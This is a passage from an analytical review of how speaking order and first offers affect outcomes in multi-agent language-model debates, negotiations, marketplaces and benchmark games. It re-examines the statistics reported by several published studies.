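These results also show how turn order can hide the effect of a trait. With speaking position held fixed, making the strong agent less agreeable raised its share of the influence by almost ten percentage points. But the less agreeable agent had 68.38% of the influence when it spoke last, and the ordinary one had 79.84% when it spoke first. A researcher who compared those two numbers and overlooked speaking position would conclude that being less agreeable reduces an agent's influence.

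### Why putting the right answer last can also help

These results seem to conflict with *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which statements carried more weight when they came later in the input. But in that experiment's main test, the experimenters could rearrange finished answers in the input, rather than the order in which the models spoke. Ten copies of a model each answered a question alone, then read the others' answers and answered again. In one arrangement, "Truth Last", the experimenters put all the correct answers at the end of the input before the copies read them.

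The gains were large for small models. On logical deduction puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B scored 41.2% with the ordinary arrangement and 64.0% with the correct answers last. GPT-4o mini gained less, from 87.2% to 90.4%, and Qwen-Plus stayed at 94.0%. The paper says in one sentence that "Truth First" gave the best results, but its results table and conclusions make clear that this is a mistake.

A further test used 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to the same puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B read all 80 and gave its own answer. With every solution in the input, these were its success rates on three puzzles, each from 50 attempts:

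| Puzzle | Correct solutions first, incorrect last | Alternating | Incorrect solutions first, correct last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars ordered by age | 0% | 56% | 94% |
| Fruit ordered by price | 4% | 44% | 100% |
| Books on a shelf | 2% | 14% | 78% |

Every column used the same solutions, so the balance of opinion was the same too. When the input already contained 40 correct solutions, adding ten or fewer incorrect ones after them was enough to cut the success rate to about half. The evidence comes from only three puzzles and one small model, but a difference between 0% and 94% is unlikely to be due to chance.

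This is a context position effect, and it can coexist with the first speaker's advantage that Xu and colleagues found. In *Key Decision-Makers*, every agent writes its first answer alone, so a correct answer exists before anyone decides where to put it. Moving that answer to the end makes it the last thing the other agents read. In a sequential debate, the last agent reads the others' answers before writing its first, and the correct answer may never be written, in which case a favourable position can't help it.

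Position is also unlikely to explain much of the 21-point difference in the sequential debates. Eleven of the twelve turns come in the same sequence in both orders, and from the second round on, the first of the two weak agents always speaks right after the strong agent. Any advantage for the latest text would therefore help the strong agent about equally in either order.

Another difference is that "Truth Last" sorts the answers by whether they are correct, which requires an answer key. A strong agent is right more often than the others, but a team can't know in advance when it will be right. The experimenters therefore also tried putting the most widely shared answer last. On the logic puzzles, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 8.8 points and GPT-4o mini's by 2.0.

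The comparison between fixed and random orders in *Key Decision-Makers* can't show whether speaking order matters, because the agents write simultaneously within each round. According to the paper, the random version changes both the speaking order and the relative positions of the viewpoints. But in the first round of debate, each agent gets the same answers from the same agents under both versions, and only their arrangement differs. Over several rounds, the arrangement can change what the agents write next, but not whose answers each agent receives.

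Fixed and random speaking orders produced no significant difference in accuracy. This is expected even if position matters a great deal. A fixed order chosen without regard to who is right is one of the possible random orders, so across many questions the correct answers come early about as often as late, and the advantages and disadvantages of position average out.

The agents agreed with one another more under the fixed order, perhaps because they all read the same answers last, whereas random orders emphasise different answers for different agents. If so, the order could change how a group reaches its decisions without changing its accuracy, and a study that measured only accuracy would miss the change.

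### Three judges with different habits

Groups also discuss questions that, unlike quiz questions, have no answer anyone can check. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took 3,272 Reddit quarrels and chose the 1,000 that had divided human readers the most. Besides the two-model debates described earlier, they ran sequential debates among GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in all six speaking orders. These debates include a middle speaker, which the experiment with strong and weak agents did not have.

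Debates that Claude opened ended in the first round nearly 90% of the time, whichever model came next. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude third, the group cleared the person who had posted the story in over 70% of cases, but that effect disappeared when GPT-4.1 went first and Claude second. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude. A model's effect on the group therefore depends on its position, which model speaks next, and how easily that next model changes its verdict.

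To separate these habits, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the verdicts. It estimates two multipliers on a language model's odds of giving a verdict. One applies if the language model gave that verdict in the previous round, and the other applies each time another language model has already given it. A multiplier of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Its own previous verdict | Others' verdicts in earlier rounds | Others' verdicts in the same round |
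|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 were evenly split between two verdicts and another model had just given one of them, GPT-4.1 would choose that verdict about 90% of the time (odds of 9.2 to 1). Gemini would do so about 84% of the time and Claude about 51%. Once GPT-4.1 has given its own verdict, that verdict influences it nearly as strongly as the other model's did.

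In the two-model debates, GPT-4.1 deferred to the other model mostly when it had not yet committed to an answer, and a strong agent that speaks last may do the same. If the strong Gemini models behave as GPT-4.1 did, letting every agent commit to an answer before hearing the others would protect the strong agent. But they might not, because when Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 debated simultaneously, Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2% of cases and GPT-4.1 in only 0.6%.

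In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's two-model debates, by contrast, seeing the other model's verdict in the same round roughly halved DeepSeek-V3.2's odds of giving the same one. Speaking before DeepSeek would have given a model little advantage, so the size and even the direction of a first-mover effect can depend on which model responds.

These results show that speaking order can change whom the group blames, but not which order produces better judgements, because the quarrels have no agreed answers. In simultaneous debates, telling the models to value consensus as much as correctness made all three change their verdicts more often, but it didn't remove the differences between them, and GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible.

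### When the first speaker's effect fades

The first speaker's influence doesn't always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) ran political debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a neutral one in all six speaking orders, and scored the agents' attitudes throughout each debate.

Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. The Republican, Democrat and neutral agents all leaned further right in the opening statements and early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

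The early shift may have worn off because the partisan agents had assigned political identities to return to. In a quiz debate, an agent that adopts a wrong answer in the first round has no such identity to return to. The timing of the measurement also matters, because the first-mover effect was clear in the opening rounds but had almost disappeared by the end. A debate that stops at the first agreement, as in the Reddit experiments, may never get past the early rounds.

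For their main experiments, the researchers settled on a single order of neutral, Republican, Democrat. This keeps either partisan from setting the tone at the start, but because the Republican always speaks before the Democrat, only the Democrat can respond to the other's opening statement in its own. Any difference between the two parties in those experiments could partly reflect the speaking order.

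### One against one

In a debate between two agents, neither can be outnumbered. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, used such debates to study rudeness. The agents took opposite sides on a topic, such as whether to ban gambling, and each tried to convince the other. The debate ended when they agreed, so no outside judge chose the winner. In some debates both agents were polite, and in others one was mildly, moderately or heavily rude.

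The agent that spoke first won more often than chance with all three models, on both sides of the question:

| Model | Win rate when the supporter opened | Win rate when the opponent opened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 57.8% | 62.3% |

Each figure is the win rate of the side that spoke first. Splitting the results by side rules out the possibility that the side with better arguments happened to go first more often. With Llama, the supporter won 68.7% of the debates it opened. Assuming every debate had a winner, it won only 32.3% of those its opponent opened.

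Rudeness is harder to rule out as an explanation. The rude agent won between 60% and 75% of its debates, depending on the model and the side. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold don't report how they chose the opener or how often the rude agent went first, so the measured effects of rudeness and speaking order could each partly reflect the other.

The win rates still limit how much the two effects can overlap. If rudeness were the only cause and the rude agent always opened, the opener would win exactly as often as the rude agent. With Llama, the opener won about 68% of the time and the rude agent about 61%, so rudeness can't account for the opener's whole advantage. The same holds for GPT-OSS. But with Mistral, the rude agent won about 75% of its debates and the opener about 60%, so speaking first can't account for the rude agent's whole advantage.

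Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the opening argument works as an anchor, or that models trained to please people give in too easily, but they tested neither explanation. The second is also incomplete, because two equally compliant agents would both be inclined to give in.

The rules of the debate may supply that step. Suppose each agent gives in after hearing a certain number of arguments, and the number varies from debate to debate in the same way for both. The responder hears the opener's third argument before the opener hears the responder's third. If both would give in after three, the responder gives in first and the opener wins. All such ties go to the opener, whose chance of winning is therefore

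$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,P(\text{tie}).$$

If a third of the debates ended in ties, the opener would win 67% of all debates without any anchoring. The real share of ties is unknown, so this explanation can't replace the others. But the opener could win well over half the debates even if both agents treated every argument alike, regardless of when it was made.

### What a swap measures

Xu and colleagues call the 21-point difference in influence between the two speaking orders a total effect because it includes every change in what the agents write.

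The models, questions and rules were the same in both orders, so the researchers can attribute this difference to the order. Someone arranging a similar team can use this result without knowing why the order matters, because putting the strong agent first works better on average.

Measuring the total effect of speaking order doesn't identify the mechanism, which determines what happens when the set-up changes. If the strong agent loses influence because it drops its answer before stating it, having every agent answer privately first should recover most of the loss. If it loses influence because two opponents outnumber it, adding a third weak agent ahead of it should increase the loss. If the weak agents stick with the first answer they read, neither change addresses the cause, and a weak agent that speaks first would keep its advantage.

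Xu and colleagues could narrow this down without running new debates, because they already have the strong model's solo answer to every question and its first statement in every debate. For the debates in which it speaks last, they could count how often its first statement differs from its solo answer, and how often it then loses the debate. High counts would mean that the exchange about keys was typical, and that most of the damage occurred before the strong model had argued for anything.

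## Who makes the first offer in simulated bargaining and markets

When two agents haggle over a price, the one that speaks first usually also names the first price. If it does well, the reason may be that it went first or that its price was ambitious. The difference matters because an agent that goes second can also name an ambitious price.

### Opening high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, varied the first offer but not which side made it. Two copies of the same model bargained for up to 20 turns over each of 161 items from a dataset of online haggling. Each item had a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer.

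In the ordinary condition, neither side got advice about opening offers. In the second, the seller was prompted to start above its target price. In the third, the seller got the same instruction and the buyer was warned about it. Each model played 322 negotiations per condition, two per item, with randomly drawn personalities.

The table converts their utility scores into a simpler scale, on which 0 is the buyer's target price and 100 is the seller's:

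| Model | Ordinary | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69 | 97 | 83 |

The instruction moved the average price 26 to 44 points towards the seller. When a buyer isn't told the seller's limit, a high opening offer is reasonable evidence of it, so part of this shift could be sensible inference. But buyers warned that the opening figure was inflated still paid 15 to 31 points more than in the ordinary condition.

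Anchoring may not explain all of that remainder. A seller told to open high may also concede more slowly, because the instruction implies what sort of negotiator it should be. A cleaner test would have the software write the opening figure and give the seller the same prompt every time.

Takenami and colleagues also tested buyers that write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, using OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They kept the seller's model fixed and measured how much worse each buyer did when the seller opened with a high price. The reasoning models lost less than the other buyers. The buyers' personalities did not correlate significantly with their losses.

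Deliberation is a plausible explanation, but o1 and QwQ differ from the other buyers in training as well as in reasoning. Liang and Xu avoided that problem in a smaller test by varying the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5.2, with 240 negotiations at each of three levels. With more effort, the two sides agreed sooner (in 2.53 rounds on average at the highest setting, against 2.95 at the lowest), but their shares of the profit did not change significantly. Both sides reasoned harder at the same time, though, so better resistance by one could have cancelled out better tactics by the other. These tests don't show how a current reasoning model responds to a high opening offer from a weaker one.

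### Changing the opener changes the number

The camera sales in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* varied both things. The seller opened at $550 in one condition and at $520 in another, and in a third the buyer named the first price. These were the average prices paid:

| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
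| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

The same party makes the first offer in the first two columns, so comparing them isolates the effect of the asking price. Lowering the asking price by $30 lowered the final price by $5.40 to $14.80.

In the last column, both the opening party and the number change. Two of the buyers paid less when they opened than in either of the other conditions. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more, even though the average across the three models was lower.

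The amount of the buyer's opening offer could by itself account for both falls in price. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, each dollar off the seller's opening offer lowered the price by about 42 cents. If the buyer's opening offer had an equally strong effect, an offer of about $497 would explain the whole difference between the second and third columns. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the figure is about $478. A buyer looking for a bargain would probably start well below either figure, in which case going first gave the buyer no further advantage, or even put the buyer at a disadvantage.

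That calculation assumes the pull is the same for every opening figure, but a very low offer may not sway the seller. The averages also have no measure of spread, so a difference of $10 could be noise. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

The neatest way to isolate the seat would be to give both sides the same first number. In one condition the buyer offers $450, and in the other the seller asks for $450. Any difference in the final price would then come from who spoke first. I would expect the opener to do worse at that figure, since the other side can treat it as the starting point and ask for more. With a more ambitious number, the same seat could become an advantage. *A first-mover effect in bargaining therefore needs an opening number attached to it before it means much.*

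The scoring can also depend on the opening. The MERIT score for buyers combines three things: savings relative to what the buyer was willing to pay, the discount from the seller's opening price, and how well the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The discount part is

$$\frac{P_{\text{initial}} - P_{\text{deal}}}{P_{\text{initial}} - P_{\text{cost}}}.$$

Suppose the camera cost the seller $400 and the buyer pays $450. The buyer scores 0.67 on this part if the seller opened at $550, but 0.58 if the seller opened at $520. The buyer gets the same deal either way, but looks like a better negotiator when the seller opens higher.

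### 2,160 negotiations with balanced seats

In their main experiment, Liang and Xu had the buyer open 1,080 negotiations and the seller open the other 1,080. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself. A unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Demand was either about 80 units or about 40, and only the buyer knew which. The agents could send messages with their offers, and both knew that the talks would end after ten rounds.

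Liang and Xu then correlated the opening terms with the final ones. A correlation of 1 means the opening terms predict the final terms perfectly along a straight line, and 0 means they don't help predict them linearly.

| Negotiations | Quantity, buyer opens | Quantity, seller opens | Payment, buyer opens | Payment, seller opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.911 | 0.164 | 0.862 | 0.381 |
| High demand only | 0.349 | 0.435 | 0.687 | 0.725 |
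| Low demand only | 0.310 | 0.269 | 0.628 | 0.478 |

Most of the apparent difference in the top row between the strong anchoring effect of buyers' opening offers and the weak effect of sellers' comes from the buyer knowing the level of demand. Buyers opened at 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, and the final quantities were close to those figures. Sellers couldn't tell the two cases apart and opened at 60.5 on average, so the quantity had to move up or down from there during the talks.

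A rough calculation from the averages and spreads that Liang and Xu report puts the correlation between demand and final quantity at about 0.91 when the buyer opens. The buyer's opening offer could therefore reach a correlation of 0.911 just by revealing what the buyer knows about demand, without pulling the seller toward it.

Within one level of demand, the contrast mostly disappears. Sellers' openings predicted the final terms slightly better than buyers' openings did when demand was high, but buyers' openings predicted them better when demand was low, most clearly for payment. Liang and Xu describe sellers' openings as weaker anchors, but the high-demand results don't support that.

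Even these correlations don't measure anchoring directly. They pool nine models, and a model biased toward high prices will tend to open and settle high even if its opening has no effect on the other side. They also pool several rates at which profits shrink, which both agents knew and could take into account from the start. To measure anchoring, an experimenter would have to set the opening offers, as the camera trials did with the seller's.

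Buyers received 54.1% of the joint profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. That 1.3-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about three points either way given the spread that Liang and Xu report and about a thousand negotiations for each opener. The agents' patience accounted for 90% of the variation in profit shares that the experimental factors explain, and who opened accounted for practically none.

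This is surprising because the prompts told both agents that "the proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder", yet the opener had no clear advantage. A positive result would have been hard to interpret, since the models might only have been following the prompt.

### Too small an advantage, or too large?

In Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark, the buyer gets about 47% of the profit when it makes the first offer and 43% when it responds. The models got roughly a third of this predicted four-point advantage, although the margin of error just about includes the full four.

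The first-mover advantage may be small partly because the models lean towards equal shares. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's share of the profit was about 13% in the benchmark but 40.2% with the models. When the buyer was much more patient, its share was about 91% in the benchmark but 70.9% with the models. This tendency to reduce the effect of patience would probably reduce the effect of moving first as well.

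But I don't think we can tell from the benchmark what the advantage should have been. Its formulas assume the talks can go on indefinitely, but the models bargained under a known limit of ten rounds, so the responder had the last offer.

The effect of that last offer is easiest to work out if both sides know the demand. Averaged over the experiment's four combinations of patience, the formula that assumes no limit on the number of offers gives the buyer 47% when it opens and 39% when it responds. Working backwards from a tenth and last offer instead gives the buyer 42% when it opens and 46% when it responds. About three quarters of the change comes from the setting in which both sides are very patient, because the last round is still worth waiting for.

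Private information would change these figures, as it does in Liang and Xu's benchmark. Still, with a ten-round limit, perfectly rational players might do worse by making the first offer. The 1.3-point advantage could be too small or too large, and we'd need to solve the game with the deadline and private information to know which.

### Role, seat and model

Balanced seats also make it easier to see how much depends on an agent's role. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the profit. When GPT-5.2 did the same, the buyer took 37.9%. If the buyer had always opened, this difference in how the models play buyers and sellers would have looked like a large first-mover advantage for Qwen3-Max and a first-mover disadvantage for GPT-5.2.

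The role can mislead in a contest between two models, too. Liang and Xu paired three leading models from different companies, with 240 negotiations for each choice of buyer and seller. Each side opened half the time. The shares below belong to the first model named in each row:

| Pair | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 45.7% | 44% |
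| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 40.9% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 38.8% | 59% |

A researcher who tested Gemini only as the seller and Qwen only as the buyer would see Qwen take 61.2% of the profit and conclude that Qwen was the better negotiator. Swapping the roles reverses that conclusion. Alternating which model makes the first offer wouldn't catch the mistake, because first offers were already balanced in both versions.

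Separating the effects of model, role and turn order for one pair of models takes four arrangements, in which each model plays the buyer once with the buyer opening and once with the seller opening. Averaging each model's results over all four gives a fair comparison of the models under these rules. Comparing results when the buyer opens and when the seller opens, with roles fixed, gives the effect of turn order. Comparing the same model's results as buyer and seller gives the effect of role.

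These pairings also offer some evidence that the size of the opening demand matters more than who opens. According to Liang and Xu, Gemini typically claimed 82% to 92% of the profit in its first offer, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and Qwen, as a seller, mostly added a margin to its costs. Gemini got the larger share against GPT-5.2 in both roles. It opened no more often than GPT-5.2, so going first can't explain the lead. Its large opening demands might, but Gemini also differs in how it concedes and how closely it attends to patience, and no one tested the effect of its opening offers separately.

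### A market where the first proposal wins

With several sellers, going first can bring a different kind of advantage, because the buyer may never consider the later offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, developed largely at Microsoft, in which this seems to happen. Customer agents look for restaurants or contractors that meet a request at the lowest price, and business agents try to supply them. A purchase goes like this:

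1. The customer agent searches and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It decides which of them to contact and can ask about prices or amenities.
3. A business agent replies with a message or a formal proposal listing items and prices.
4. The customer agent fetches its new messages and can pay for one of the proposals.

Agents do not take turns in this asynchronous protocol. Only businesses can send proposals, so a business's position is its proposal's place in the order of arrival.

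Bansal and colleagues tested the effects of two kinds of order. For the order of search results, they listed three identical businesses and varied their positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third position 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Every model chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

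I put little weight on that multiple. GPT-4.1, choosing among contractors, took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, which is only a 4.5-fold difference. Such a ratio is also unstable when the lower number is close to zero. The reported percentages are consistent with about 15 choices per model and setting. With 14 first choices and one third choice, the ratio is 14, and moving one choice from first to third lowers it to 6.5.

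The preference itself is harder to dismiss, because a buyer with no preference among three proposals would have less than a one in ten million chance of picking the first one 15 times out of 15.

### Why the first proposal wins

A customer agent might accept the first proposal for any of three reasons. It may stop searching once it has an acceptable offer. It may read all the offers and prefer the one that appears first in its context, which would be a position effect. Or it may treat a quick reply as a sign of good service.

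Bansal and colleagues favour the first explanation. They write that the agents were "satisficing", or settling for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. This fits the 100% results well, but the test doesn't distinguish it from the other two explanations, because the first proposal to arrive would win under all three.

The design does separate the order of arrival from the order of the search results. The strong models showed no preference among list positions, which is some evidence against a general attraction to whatever they read first. That evidence is weak because the agent can't accept a short description in a list on the spot, as it can a formal proposal.

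The market's records could narrow this down with little work. If only one proposal had arrived when the agent paid, the agent can't have chosen it for its position among several. If all three had arrived, the agent can't have stopped before seeing the others. A new test could deliver the proposals together in random order, so that a preference for the first would point to position. It could also show a random reply time next to each offer to test whether the agent rewards speed.

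Bansal and colleagues explain how they varied the list, but their account of the result doesn't say how they set the order in which proposals arrived. If they left it to the market, the order depended partly on which business the customer agent contacted first. A buyer that already favored one business might contact it first, receive its proposal first and buy from it, even if the order had no effect on its choice. Identical businesses make this less of a worry, since the buyer has little reason to prefer one.

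Another difficulty is that the businesses are identical. If their proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first one. To show that speed beats quality, as Bansal and colleagues claim, a test must include later offers that are better than the first.

Their wider results are mixed on this. When customer agents got a shortlist of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome and beat a simple program that chose at random among businesses meeting every requirement. A buyer that took the first suitable proposal at any price should do no better than that program, unless the shortlist or the order of replies happened to favour cheap businesses. So these two models probably compared prices, perhaps by asking before any formal proposal arrived.

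Lengthening the list of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals. The longer input could also have confused the agents, regardless of order.

### A fast seller can look like a good one

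Whatever the reason for it, a preference for the first proposal distorts any comparison between sellers. Imagine two business agents that make identical offers. Customers take the first proposal 90% of the time, and seller A, which runs on a small and fast model, replies first in 90% of cases. Its share of the sales is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Seller A makes 82% of the sales without being any better at selling. If seller B cuts its price a little and customers keep choosing by which offer arrives first, seller A still sells far more despite charging more. A model could therefore lose sales by spending extra time working out a better offer.

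The business that owns seller A does gain the extra sales, and paying for a faster model may be sensible, but those sales don't measure how well the model persuades or sets prices. Moving seller B to faster hardware could reverse the ranking even if both agents' proposals stayed the same, and equalising response times would remove the advantage.

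## Benchmark and game records sorted by who went first

Many benchmarks for interacting agents log who spoke or moved first, even when their designers wanted to measure something else. Anyone with the logs can sort the results by seat and compare them without running new games.

Comparing agents that went first with those that went later is sound only if the software assigned turn order without regard to which agents were playing. If a discreet model opens most of the conversations in a benchmark, first speakers will look discreet on average, even when opening a conversation makes every model reveal more.

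Sorting records by who went first is least reliable when agents influence the order themselves. In a deception game that lets agents speak as soon as they are ready, the fastest model usually speaks first, so comparing first speakers with later ones largely means comparing fast models with slower ones.

### First speakers reveal more

In *CalBench*, five agents, each with a private 16-slot calendar, schedule five meetings one after another. Three agents attend each meeting. They talk in a set order, and then each enters the meeting in its own calendar. The meeting succeeds only if all three pick the same slot. An agent may have to move an errand to make room, at a cost, and its instructions limit what it may tell the others about its errands and costs. The teams mixed seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

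To measure how much an agent revealed, the software questions the other agents after each meeting. For every slot in that agent's calendar, they rate how far their belief that the slot is taken has moved, on a scale from −3 to 3. The software compares these ratings with the real calendar. A change of 3 in the right direction counts as one slot, a smaller one as a fraction, and a change in the wrong direction as zero. The excess score subtracts a fixed allowance for what agents have to reveal to schedule anything.

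Agents averaged 4.71 on this leakage score in meetings where they spoke first and 3.78 in the others, so first speakers leaked about a quarter more. The paired test takes each agent's average score in the meetings it opened during a game and subtracts its average from the meetings in that game where it spoke later. Each agent is compared with itself, so differences in the models' general discretion cancel out. All seven models leaked more when they spoke first, by between 0.50 points (Llama 4 Maverick) and 1.30 points (Gemini 3 Flash). The difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama.

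The tasks balance how often each agent speaks first in a meeting, but not the later speaking positions, which depend on the agents' fixed numbers. The records therefore allow a comparison of first speakers with everyone else, but not of second speakers with third.

Timing could still matter, since agents may have more to reveal in early meetings. This effect averages out across whole games because every meeting has one opener and two other attendees. It may not average out for Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which always played as the same numbered agent. If that agent usually opened an early meeting, their individual results would combine the effect of opening with the effect of timing.

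The task itself probably explains much of the leak. Somebody has to suggest a time, and an opener who writes that slots 3, 7 and 12 are free reveals three slots, while a colleague who answers that 7 is fine reveals one. A model can therefore leak more when it goes first without being more careless.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the score counts right belief changes as leaks and wrong ones as zero, so even random guesses would raise it. In 90 of the games, only 52.8% of the belief changes agents reported were in the right direction, barely better than guessing. Listeners may form more beliefs, both true and false, about whoever speaks first. Subtracting the wrong changes from the right ones for each seat would show how much real information the opener gave away.

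Going first had no measurable effect on scheduling costs. The average cost above the best possible schedule was 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for later ones, and the paired difference was 0.10 with a p-value of 0.69. By a rough calculation, the true difference could still be as large as about half a point in either direction. These costs cover only meetings that the agents managed to schedule. Success can't differ between first and later speakers in the same meeting, because a meeting that fails does so for all three attendees.

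The leak is large enough to change some rankings. In games where every errand cost the same to move, Gemini 3.1 Pro's excess leakage score was 8.87 per game and Qwen's was 10.49. Each agent attends three meetings and, with balanced seating, opens one. If Gemini had opened all three, its score would have risen by roughly 2.2 points, making it look less discreet than Qwen. The gap between Llama at 5.30 and DeepSeek at 19.18 is too large for any seating plan to close.

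### What chance alone would produce

A first mover's win rate means little until we know how often it would win by chance. If $n$ agents are equally persuasive and a share $u$ of contests end without a winner, each agent wins

$$\frac{1-u}{n}$$

of the contests. In a two-player game with 20% draws, the chance rate is 40%, so a first player who wins 45% of the time has an advantage.

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had open models draft laws for problems such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The mixed groups had ten agents, each running a different model, and the same-model groups had five copies of one model.

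| Group | Agents | First proposer's rule prevailed | Chance rate with no undecided contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | 10 | 12% of runs | 10% |
| Same model | 5 | 25% of runs | 20% |

In Hota and Jokinen's results, the first-mover advantage is almost the same relative to chance in mixed groups (1.2 times the chance rate) and same-model groups (1.25 times). They suggest that mixing models weakens the advantage and that using copies of one model strengthens it, but their same-model groups were half the size of the mixed ones. This doubled the chance rate, which accounts for ten of the 13 points between the two results.

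Neither result is clearly above chance. In the 24 mixed runs, 12% is about three wins, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. In the 40 same-model runs, 25% is ten wins, compared with eight expected by chance. If all agents were equally persuasive, results at least this high would occur 44% of the time in the mixed groups and 27% of the time in the same-model groups.

Undecided votes lower the chance rates. In the mixed groups, 30 of the 120 rounds had no winner, so the chance rate for a round falls to 7.5%. Three wins in 24 runs would still be unsurprising by chance alone.

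Copies of one model should be equally persuasive, so the agents' average win rate gives the chance rate for same-model groups. Hota and Jokinen report this average for four models, ranging from 6% for Llama 2, whose copies voted for themselves 87% of the time, to 19% for Gemma 3. At the mean of about 14%, ten or more wins in 40 runs would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so the same-model groups may have had a real first-mover advantage. The calculation is rough because it applies single-round win rates to whole-run outcomes and leaves out six of the ten models.

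In the mixed groups, the right baseline also depends on which models went first. DeepSeek-R1 won 17.5% of all rounds and Llama 3 won 0.8%, so a 12% win rate would be low for DeepSeek-R1 but very high for Llama 3. The 10% baseline applies only if every model was equally likely to go first, and Hota and Jokinen don't report how often each one did.

It isn't clear what going first meant in these games. The agents wrote their proposals independently in every round, so the "first proposer" may have been just the first agent on the software's list. Any advantage would then come from the position of its proposal in the voters' context, since they read all the proposals before choosing one.

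### Opposite effects in different models

An average over many models can also hide large seat effects. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in a tower-defence game, a card battle and a duel between teams of three characters. The models chose their units or skills within a budget, and a simulator played out the fight. Every model faced the same three opponents: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

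Yuan and colleagues measured the first-move effect as a model's win rate when it moved first minus its win rate when it moved second. For most models the difference was within about five points of zero. But Gemini 2 Flash gained 13.2 points from moving first, while Qwen-Max lost 16.7 and ChatGPT-4o lost 21.7.

These models are history now, and their individual results are no guide to current ones. The problem they create for a ranking is general, though. Overall, Gemini 2 Flash won 34.4% of its games and Qwen-Max won 30.5%. If each moved first in half of them, their win rates by seat were about:

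| Model | Moving first | Moving second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 41.0% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen-Max | 22.2% | 38.9% | 30.5% |
| Average of the two | 31.6% | 33.3% | 32.5% |

The average effect of moving first is less than two points, but turn order can still determine which model ranks higher. Gemini would lead Qwen-Max by 19 points on a benchmark where the tested model always starts, while Qwen-Max would lead by 11 if the tested model always responded. The ranking would reverse even though each benchmark gives every model the same seat.

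To see why, write $w$ for a model's average win rate over the two seats, $d$ for what it gains by moving first and $q$ for the share of games in which it does. Its score is

$$w + \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)d.$$

If $d$ is the same for every model, any shared $q$ shifts their scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If $d$ varies between models, a shared $q$ can change the ranking unless $q$ is exactly one half.

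Yuan and colleagues set $q$ to one half by having each pair of models play in both orders. This removes the distortion from the overall score, but a company that needs an agent to respond to other people's opening moves should still look at the agent's win rate when it moves second.

The exact size of these effects is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues report 4,320 rounds, with each model playing 360, half of them in each seat. If the rounds were independent, a difference of up to about ten points could easily be chance. Most of the 12 effects fall within that margin, but the three large ones exceed it.

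But the rounds probably weren't independent, because each model played the same opponent five rounds in a row and could reuse a winning plan. In the extreme case where all five rounds always end the same way, the margin of error is about 23 points, larger than even ChatGPT-4o's effect. The true margin is between 10 and 23 points.

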